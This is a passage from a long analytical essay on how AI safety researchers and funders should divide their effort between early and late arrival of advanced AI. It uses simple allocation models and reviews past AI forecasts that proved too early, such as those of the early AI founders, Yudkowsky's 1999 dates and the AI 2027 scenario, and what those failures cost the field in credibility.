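A short timeline also leaves a field less time to disagree. If the 100 researchers in the simulation had time for only fifty rounds, those in the complete network would usually have reached agreement, while those in the ring would probably still be far from it. AI safety researchers who may have only three years can't wait for slow, reliable agreement, so they should share their results promptly. A funder could still pay a few of them to continue with the ten-year theory. The value of that work depends on the chance that AI arrives late enough for them to finish, and on how much good the finished theory would do.

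## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

A community with limited people and money can't fully pursue both theoretical work that takes ten years and tests that would help within months. It has to divide its effort among possible arrival dates, and the most likely date is a poor guide because early arrival might be less likely but give people far more opportunity to change the outcome. The number of people already working on each possibility also matters, because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first.

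A simple model combines these considerations:

*value of the effort aimed at a period = probability × leverage × f(effort)*

The probability is the chance that AI arrives in that period, and leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described leverage in a talk as roughly how much a year of someone's best work would affect the outcome if that scenario came true. The function f describes how the benefit grows with effort. When returns diminish, each additional unit of effort adds less benefit than the one before.

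Suppose a community gives AI a 30% chance of arriving early, 40% of arriving in a middle period and 30% of arriving late, and that leverage is 2 for early arrival and 1 for the others. Suppose also that the benefit grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort does twice the good. Probability times leverage is then 0.6 for early arrival, 0.4 for the middle period and 0.3 for late arrival. If the community gives them shares *a*, *b* and *c* of its effort, the total value is:

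*0.6√a + 0.4√b + 0.3√c*

The split is best when a little more effort would add the same benefit in every period, since otherwise the community could gain by moving someone to a period where they would add more. With square-root returns, each period's share is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09, so the shares are 59%, 26% and 15%.

| Split (early / middle / late) | Value |
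|---|---|
| 59% / 26% / 15% (the best split) | 0.78 |
| Equal thirds | 0.75 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% (matching the probabilities) | 0.75 |
| Everything on early arrival | 0.60 |
| Everything on the middle period, the likeliest | 0.40 |

Preparing only for the most likely period achieves about half of what the community could achieve. Dividing effort equally among the three periods loses only 4%, so a community that covers every period does fairly well even if it gets the proportions wrong.

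The best split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns were constant, all effort should go to early arrival, because each unit would add 0.6 there and less elsewhere. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of effort, returns would diminish faster than in the example, and the best split would be more even, at 46%, 31% and 23%. Some work has increasing returns at first. For example, one person can't found a research field, so a very small community may do better to concentrate on one period.

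### Do people have to disagree to divide the work?

Suppose ten people share the forecast in the example and choose in turn, each going where one more person would add the most. The first chooses early arrival. The second chooses the middle period, where the first person adds 0.4, because a second person on early arrival would add only 0.25, which is 0.6 × (√2 − 1). The third chooses late arrival and adds 0.3. By the end, six people work on early arrival, three on the middle period and one on late arrival, which is the best that ten people can do. They can reach this split without disagreeing about the forecast, but each person has to see where the others are working.

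If they can't see this, each will work out that early arrival has the highest product of probability and leverage, so all ten will choose it and the value will be 0.60. Disagreement can then happen to help. If 20 people in a community of 100 who can't see one another's work are convinced that AI will come early, 50 expect it in the middle period and 30 late, and everyone prepares for the date they expect, the value rises to 0.72. But nothing makes people's beliefs match the best split. If 10 expect early arrival, 10 the middle period and 80 late arrival, the value is 0.58, slightly worse than if everyone had worked on early arrival.

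People who agree could also draw lots to decide what to work on, with a 59% chance of being assigned to early arrival, 26% to the middle period and 15% to late arrival. With enough people, this would come close to the best split even if nobody could see anyone else's work, though few people would choose their career by lottery.

AI safety is somewhere between these cases. Researchers can read one another's papers and many funders publish their grants, but much of the work inside AI companies is confidential. People also differ in what they can do. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney suggests that people already in AI companies or key government posts should focus more on very early arrival and high-school students more on late arrival, even if they all share the same forecast.

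Cotton-Barratt recommended much the same approach in his talk. He advised the community to discuss the probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together, and individuals to ask where the community's split of effort differs from the best one and what they are well placed to correct. He thought people should plan most projects around one main scenario, because those who look only for things that would be useful whenever AI arrives can miss the best opportunities. People should still check that a project wouldn't do harm in other scenarios.

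### Does effort do more good if AI comes early?

The example assumed that leverage was twice as high for early arrival. The usual argument for higher leverage is that if AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's contribution will be a larger part of the total.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on this. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done, which means that an extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to that total. This gives:

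*value of early work / value of late work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is late / total work if AI is early)*

Relevance accounts for people being better able to foresee what will be useful soon than what will be useful later. The median estimates from researchers at his institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but extra work on it was about 3.3 times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

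That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed the opposite extreme, in which attention to each problem grows exponentially and a 1% boost today remains a 1% boost for good. What matters then is how much work people had already done on each problem. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much, so the value ratio was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The individual estimates also varied enormously: total work would be 1.4 times as great if AI came late according to one researcher, and 30 times according to another. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. (His early period ended in 2035, so it contains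 many of today's medians. The current dispute is mostly about how to divide what he treated as one period.)

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines that most people should focus on short timelines. He gives a chance of perhaps 25% that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years. Apart from neglect, his reasons are that it is easier to design an approach for a world that has changed less, that people think more practically about the near future, and that early arrival is riskier, which he thinks gives most kinds of work more leverage.

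The last of these reasons depends on how great the risk is. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. On the kind of curve it uses, the gain from a little more preparation is proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the chance of success. If early arrival lowers *Q* from 90% to 50%, the gain nearly triples, from 0.09 to 0.25. If it lowers *Q* from 50% to 1%, the gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, because hardly anything people do would be enough.

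Delaney lists arguments for focusing on early arrival and for focusing on late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should work on that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should expect people to avoid it mostly if AI arrives late, and may do more good by preparing for that case. Late arrival also gives junior people time to reach influential positions, and leaves time for work that must be done in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some international agreements. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to AI safety advocates has a reason to plan for a later administration.

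Delaney finds the arguments for focusing on early arrival a bit stronger. He tentatively suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. For someone with Scott Alexander's forecast, this would be around 2028. Delaney calls his suggestion very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effect of their work across every possible date.

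### How much the future would be worth

These arguments all concern how far people can reduce the risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

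To estimate how well the future would go without an AI takeover, each of them guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. Each probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the earlier conditions in the table hold. Extreme concentration of power here means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources.

| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
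|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

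Both put the value highest for 2035. If AI comes sooner, they see more danger that a few people will seize power. If it comes much later, they expect China to have more influence over it, which they think would make a good future less likely. They disagree a lot about how likely people with good values are to hold power, but this hardly affects the comparison between dates, because a probability that is equally low for every date cancels out.

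The future is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027. The note also puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 58% to 93%. The 93% figure seems to be a mistake, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which would make her figure about 75%.

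MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well should focus on early arrival, because they can plausibly achieve the extra reduction in risk if AI comes early. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time to hire and train people, which would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. Funders might eventually also be able to hire AI workers, who wouldn't need training. MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, and that direct work should focus on the earlier part of that range and funding on the later part.

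For work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing coups that use AI, the note favours focusing on scenarios where advanced AI is more than ten years away. This work is wasted if AI takes over, and MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, because progress will probably be slower and people will have learned more about safety. They aren't sure whether people could improve the future more or less by then. People would understand the problems better, but governments or Chinese companies might be running the leading AI projects, and the AI safety community would probably have less influence over them.

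Forethought's estimates are very fragile. Taylor calls several of her numbers illegible guesses. She and MacAskill initially expected the future to be worth most if AI came late, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the useful part is the reminder to count the value of the future at all.

Although Greenblatt disagrees with them, he too would have most experienced researchers prepare for early arrival. The objection he finds most persuasive is that much of the community's effort should go towards improving the future, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

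The dispute over leverage matters less to a community that already puts some effort into every period. If leverage in the example were equal for all dates, the best split would be about 26% early, 47% middle and 26% late. A community that kept to a split of 59%, 26% and 15% would lose only about 6% of the possible value, while one that put all its effort into early arrival would lose nearly half.

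### Can work for early arrival also help later?

Greenblatt also expects work for early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true. This could change the best split a great deal. Suppose that, in the example, 20% of the effort aimed at early arrival also counts towards each of the other periods, and that nothing carries over the other way. The best choice is then to put all the effort into early arrival, which gives a value of 0.91. The middle and late periods still get some effort this way, and the first bit of effort in a period is the most valuable.

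This result assumes that the work that carries over can replace work designed for late arrival. Tests of current AI systems might teach researchers things they will still use in 2040. But if controlling much more capable systems requires a theory that takes ten years to develop, no number of tests will supply it. The case for concentrating on early arrival is strongest when late arrival mainly requires more of the work already done for early arrival.

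A related argument is that preparation for early arrival should come first because preparation for late arrival can wait. Delaney agrees that it is easier to switch from a plan for early arrival to one for late arrival than the reverse, because people who find they have more time can use some of it to make a new plan. But he notes that some plans, such as building a community, take years however hard people work, so people can't catch up at the end. MacAskill and Taylor likewise think that work for early arrival builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but that delaying some long projects has a real downside.

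### Projects that take five years

In an essay for Forethought, Ord considers the same problem from the point of view of someone choosing a project. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus so heavily on early arrival that they may be betting on it rather than hedging against it.

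Ord gives the example of a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to write it, publish it and let people read it. He used to think AI was too close for him to write another, but he gives only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline. The same reasoning applies to doctorates, new organisations and new research fields, some of which can grow enormously. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

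Ord recognises that long projects have another disadvantage besides the chance of finishing too late. Safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of work that gets results soon, sometimes by more than the risk of being too late lowers the value of a long project. Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as a person's best quick option before accounting for either effect. A 20% chance that AI arrives first lowers the ratio to 2.4, and if neglect doubles the value of quick work, the ratio falls to 1.2, so the long project is still slightly better. With a 50% chance that AI arrives first, the ratio is 0.75 and the quick option is better. A person with a much shorter timeline than Ord's can therefore accept his whole argument and still decide against a long project such as writing a book.

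Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He also advises anyone preparing for late arrival to rely less on current circumstances. By 2035, the leading companies and core technologies could be different, and voters might be much angrier about AI. A plan that depends on knowing the right person at today's leading company may be useless by then, and some policies that are politically impossible now may be possible.

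### How fast should donors spend?

Donors can also save their money and decide later, which makes their problem different from a researcher's. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the money for work on AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over how people develop AI, and invests the rest. The chance of success depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by the time AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer then searched numerically for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success.

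The best spending rate was usually between 5% and 35% of the money a year over the following decade, while the community's actual rate was estimated at no more than 3%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate was about 30% a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. A harder problem meant spending faster if AI was likely to come early, but saving more if it was likely to come late.

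In the model, funders who expect early arrival should rarely save money in the hope that AI comes late, but those who expect late arrival should sometimes spend as though it were early. They should do this when influence will soon become expensive or fade quickly, and research is a poor substitute for it. Cook thought influence was both fading quickly and becoming expensive. He guessed that influence over AI companies halves in about three years and that more and more people would compete for it.

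The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of his estimates. The model also handles research by people outside the community poorly, which matters most if AI comes late. Cook counted $32.3 billion as the community's wealth, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

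*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. One likely reason is that donors in that model also value the money they have left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. So donors who share a timeline can still disagree about how fast to spend if they differ on what else they want the money for.

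Donors might also save money to fund research later, when AI can do much of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a related choice, in which developers can pause once for safety research and must decide when. In its model, waiting helps only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and earlier findings would also have gone out of date. In one case, the best time to start the pause didn't change even though research productivity tripled over the period. The model leaves out delays in research and the possibility that safety work speeds up AI, but it suggests that better tools alone are a weak reason to put off research.

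### How the community divides its effort now

Nobody seems to have published figures on how AI safety funding or staff are divided between early and late arrival. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 2025 grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder in the field, and finds that about 86% of the money went to AI. It doesn't separate work for early arrival, such as emergency planning, from work for late arrival, such as a new doctoral programme. In a February 2026 survey of people concerned with existential risk, 22% of the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% did by 2035. These forecasts are weak evidence of what the respondents work on.

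Without a count, people have different impressions of how effort is currently divided. Ord sees many more pleas for work on very early arrival than on late arrival, and thinks the community probably does too few projects that take five years or more, though he admits it is hard to know everything people are doing. Others in the field claim that much current safety work is useful mainly if AI is more than fifteen years away, and that hardly any research on problems other than alignment covers how to solve them if AI comes soon.

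*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that funders support research that reduces the uncertainties most relevant to decisions. One easy example would be to count projects by the date when they are expected to become useful. Funders could ask each applicant for that date, and how much of the work's value would remain if AI came five years earlier or ten years later than expected.

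The answers could change what people should do next, even if their forecasts stayed the same. Suppose the community in the example has 80% of its effort on early arrival, 15% on the middle period and 5% on late arrival. One more person would do twice as much good working on late arrival as on early arrival. If the split is instead 40%, 30% and 30%, that person would do about 1.7 times as much good working on early arrival as on late arrival.

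## What did it cost when AI was expected too soon?

A community that prepares for early arrival loses something if AI comes late. It may have passed over slow projects that it would have had time to finish, and the people it warned may stop listening. Researchers have expected advanced AI too soon before, so there is some evidence of how large such losses are. Four questions help to compare the cases:

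- How widely did people share the forecast?
- Who dissented?
- What did people lose when it failed?
- Would more disagreement have prevented the loss?

Famous cases can't show how often a consensus fails, because people remember them for having failed. Suppose 100 communities each settle on a forecast, and 80 of the forecasts are right. If historians write about 15 of the 20 failures but only 5 of the 80 successes, three-quarters of the cases in their books will be failures, although only a fifth of the forecasts failed. The cases are still useful for seeing how a failed consensus causes damage.

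### The first AI researchers

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

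Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down such forecasts for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. He found that they were optimistic, but that later writers had exaggerated a good deal. Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in rough physical work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. Like Scott Alexander in 2026, he distinguished between what machines could do and what work they would take over. His technical forecast was still bold. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* quotes another statement of his from 1960, that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years.

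Minsky may never have made the most notorious forecast attributed to him. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article contained obvious mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". According to the same article, many other researchers thought 15 years was more realistic.

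The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast for advanced AI several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an explosion in machine intelligence. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier.

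It is hard to tell how many researchers shared this optimism. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers don't mention a date, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The field therefore had no consensus by 1972 that such computers would arrive soon, though some of the respondents may have been more hopeful a decade earlier.

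There were prominent dissenters, too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded, and when they did they often misrepresented him. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component has a function that anyone can easily describe. (Today's neural networks fit that description rather well.)

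The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, one of the most important funders, wasn't relying on the founders' dates either. In 1960 he guessed that people and computers would work as partners for perhaps 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, and added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He later directed the office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that generously funded AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford.

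### What the failed forecasts cost the field

The first large funding cut came in 1966. ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would do so soon. The American government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill described his review as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and talking to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought that work on factory automation had been worthwhile and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists, but he was dismissive of "pure" AI research. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes,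 the government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the forecasts. Lighthill did write of disappointed hopes. In automated theorem proving, for example, the number of possibilities to search grew so fast that more powerful computers barely helped. He was complaining about weak results, though people had hoped for more partly because of what the founders had said. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given Lighthill some direction before he began, and that he believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Communications of the ACM goes further, arguing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

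In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, because legislators worried after Vietnam that the military had too much power over universities. That law would have hurt AI laboratories even if Simon had never predicted a date.

The forecasts had probably also brought in some of the money that the laboratories later lost. AI had few products to sell, so its leading researchers depended on persuading a handful of sponsors that a spectacular success was near. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in the early 1980s that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. Counting only the cuts therefore overestimates the net cost of the optimism.

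The field as a whole kept growing. Communications of the ACM reports that the main American association of AI enthusiasts had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts fell mostly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period.

A second, deeper slump began in the late 1980s, after investors had become excited about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Forecasts of human-level AI had little to do with this slump. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992.

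Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades, partly because they remembered how badly the earlier forecasts had failed. This silence may have been the most lasting harm from those forecasts. The next survey he knew of took place in 2005, 33 years after the first.

There was already plenty of disagreement, so more of it would probably not have prevented these losses, but sponsors heard mostly from one small circle. As late as 1977, Simon, Minsky, their fellow founder John McCarthy, and people taught by Simon or by his former students gave six of the nine invited papers at the field's main international conference. If sponsors had seen a survey like the 1972 one ten years earlier, they might have promised less to their own superiors and had less reason to feel misled.

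### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to make people worry about AI, at first worried more about nanotechnology. In 1999, aged about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive no later than 2010. He thought the best defence was to build a superintelligent AI first. In 2001 the institute that later became MIRI estimated that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

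Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected these and other examples after Yudkowsky declared that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

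Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been barely out of his teens and had publicly disowned everything he wrote in or before 2001. The institute had also called its forecast only a guess that depended heavily on funding, and its range extended to 2020. Others answered that disowning a mistake doesn't remove it from a forecaster's record. Garfinkel later added that people that age rarely start an organisation and devote years to a belief in imminent extinction, so the episode reveals more than a silly school essay would. But he conceded that his examples didn't settle how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

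Richard Ngo objected that people who enter a new field early should expect a mixed record, and that many others have a clean one only because they never made a big claim. He thought people should look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth taking seriously rather than for exact probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this was no reason to trust his numbers. On timelines Garfinkel's point seems stronger, because adopting someone else's date means trusting their number.

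Yudkowsky has since accepted that these dates were wrong. But he thinks it unreasonable to blame his younger self for naming years without a probability distribution, because almost nobody attached one to such forecasts in 1999. He also gives his younger self credit for being wrong so plainly that he noticed. He now generally declines to name years, which protects him from missing another date, but critics complain that nobody can check a warning without a date.

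Few people shared these forecasts, and they did little direct harm. The institute spent some of its early years on a new programming language and on designs for an AI, none of which seems to have produced anything useful. The greater danger was that it might have succeeded in building superintelligence. Yudkowsky's deadline made it look prudent to do this as fast as possible, and he hadn't yet recognised how hard it would be to make superintelligence safe.

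A dissenter could have helped a lot here, but only one with a very different view. In 1999, Yudkowsky cited a date from Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, who was then predicting about 2013. Drexler's date was three years from Yudkowsky's own, and both were too early.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues published one detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Their median forecasts were already somewhat later than 2027, and soon moved later still. In mid-2025, one of them wrote that he had believed in a timeline that short when he worked on the scenario. He now gave even odds that advanced AI would arrive by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said twelve months before.

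The group's forecasts have since moved back towards the scenario, most sharply in November 2026, though they are for different milestones and so don't form a single series. It is too early to count *AI 2027* among the failures, because 2027 hasn't begun.

The scenario reached far more people than other forecasts did. It had its own website with elaborate animations, and someone made a YouTube video about it. Some readers thought the whole community shared its year. In mid-2025 a LessWrong user wrote as though January 2028 would be a fair test of the community's fears. A commenter replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. The user had been part of the community since 2011 but hadn't known this, and had heard almost entirely from people who worried about the next few years.

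Some people who think 2027 was too early still defend the attention it got, because governments need to act now only if AI is coming soon. But they expect many readers to conclude that the community confidently predicted a very early date, and to hold the community responsible later. One of them offered to help write a similar scenario with a longer timeline. Such scenarios would take little effort and would show outsiders that the community disagrees about timelines.

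### Does one missed date discredit everyone?

If a predicted year passes and nothing dramatic happens, outsiders may stop listening to the whole community, including members who always thought the year too early. Someone in the field with longer timelines described this danger in 2023, when prominent scientists and political leaders had begun to take the risk of extinction seriously. He argued that if advanced AI takes more than ten years to arrive, the alarm of 2023 will look silly by 2028, the politicians who responded to it will be embarrassed, and they will be hard to persuade again just as the risk becomes acute.

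Some people think this has already started. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf, because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world and people were starting to discount the warnings. Old mistakes can also count against people who didn't make them. Muehlhauser did his study partly because he kept hearing the argument that AI forecasts from about fifty years earlier had been too optimistic, so current ones probably were too.

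An AI safety advocate who doubted Roose's claim asked people on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many already agreed with the advocate, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. Some replies pointed instead to proposals for strict rules on models above a certain size, when companies had already released larger ones without disaster. Outsiders understandably mistake such precautionary proposals for forecasts.

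Events can also restore credibility. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits that he once thought devoting a career to AI was a bad bet, but he now thinks the people who did so were right that the technology would be a huge deal. If AI keeps improving, the public may not care much that a forecaster was off by a few years. Others reply that impressive AI would make the warnings look foolish if people enjoyed its benefits and saw none of the predicted harm.

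A successful warning can also damage credibility. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded there had never been a problem. If *AI 2027* persuades governments to slow AI down, people may similarly conclude that its warning was unfounded.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Pollsters could measure the effect by asking people how much they trust AI safety researchers before and after a well-known date, such as the end of 2027.

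### How much should a missed date count?

A missed date is only weak evidence against a wide forecast. Suppose an outsider is choosing between two forecasts, which she thinks equally likely to be the better guide. One is the distribution of Kokotajlo's that Ord reproduced, now out of date, which gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033. The other comes from a sceptic, who gives 5% and 10%. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo had given that outcome a 72% chance and the sceptic had given it 95%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Kokotajlo's is the better guide becomes:

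*0.72 / (0.72 + 0.95) ≈ 43%*

The outsider should trust him a little less than before. She should react very differently to a forecaster who had given a 90% chance of arrival by January 2029 and 99% by January 2033.

| No transformative AI by | Trust in the wide forecast | Trust in the narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| January 2029 | 43% | 10% |
| January 2033 | 29% | 1% |

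The wide forecaster also has to move his median from 2030 to 2033, even if he has learned only that advanced AI has not yet arrived. Once the period to which he gave a 28% chance has passed without it, the remaining 72% divides in half at about the start of 2033. Keeping the 2030 date would be a mistake, though critics may accuse him of moving the goalposts if he changes it.

This defence gets weaker with each date that passes, as the last row shows. Also, only forecasters who published their whole distribution in advance can use it. Someone who heard only "2027" will reasonably treat it as a narrow forecast.

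In the example, the trust that Kokotajlo loses goes to the sceptic, raising trust in the sceptic from 50% to 57%. If outsiders know that the sceptic also belongs to the AI safety community, a missed date need not lower their trust in the community as a whole. But if outsiders think everyone in it expected 2027, they have no reason to distinguish between its members.

### The proposal to reassess in 2028

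*Consider chilling out in 2028*, the LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes that the AI safety community agree in advance to seriously rethink its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. The author compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. Without such an agreement, the author expects people to conclude in 2028 that their timelines were a little too short and that AGI is still just around the corner.

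The main objection was that 2028 was too early. One commenter estimated that about 80% of the forecasts people had registered would not look doubtful by then. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, arguing that companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the current rate much beyond 2030. If AI hasn't become transformative by then, progress should slow, and everyone will have a strong reason to lengthen their timelines. The author seems to have accepted the objection to 2028.

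January 2028 has since become a better test for at least one group. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so if none exists by the end of that year and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the group will have been wrong about something it thought likely. January 2028 would still be a poor test of Ord's and Erdil's forecasts, which have medians of 2038 and 2045. A single test date makes sense only if the whole community has the same forecast. Each forecaster could instead write down what they expect to see by certain dates, and how much they would change their forecast if they didn't see it.

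The condition is also vague, and the author admits not knowing how to define a situation that feels "basically like it does today". The acceleration METR reported at Anthropic suggests that 2028 may not feel much like 2025 in any case.

### Careers, savings and burnout

*Consider chilling out in 2028* also discusses how short timelines affect the people who believe them. Its author has heard people in the community say there is no point in saving for retirement, and ask whether it is ethical to have children who may not live to grow up. The author thinks fear can help people escape a burning house, but that people who stay frightened for decades will be exhausted long before they solve the problem.

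These are one person's observations, and they don't show how many people stopped saving or came to regret it. People who replied to the post had different experiences. One had taken about a decade to get over despair, caused partly by learning about threats to humanity's survival, and was now happier and more productive. Another had worked about as hard as possible since 2015 and didn't expect to change that if AI came five years sooner or fifteen years later. The *AI 2027* author whose timeline had lengthened said the change was a relief after four years in which it had only got shorter.

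The evidence about careers is slightly better, and includes Ord's change of mind about whether he had time to write another book. Matthews gives examples of people who bet on AI early and did well. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. But people who leave a doctorate for a project that comes to nothing are unlikely to appear in any such list.

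## What did it cost when AI was expected too late?

The damage from a forecast that is too late is harder to see than the damage from one that is too early. People don't feel misled when AI improves ahead of schedule, but they may have put off work they now need. Most AI forecasters have moved their dates much earlier since 2020, so some of this damage may already have happened. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is the natural place to start, because so many people in AI safety deferred to it.

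### How Cotra reached a median of 2052

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, when she asked for comments on her model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called the biological anchors report. She set a high bar for transformative AI, defining it as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She estimated when a developer could afford to train it.

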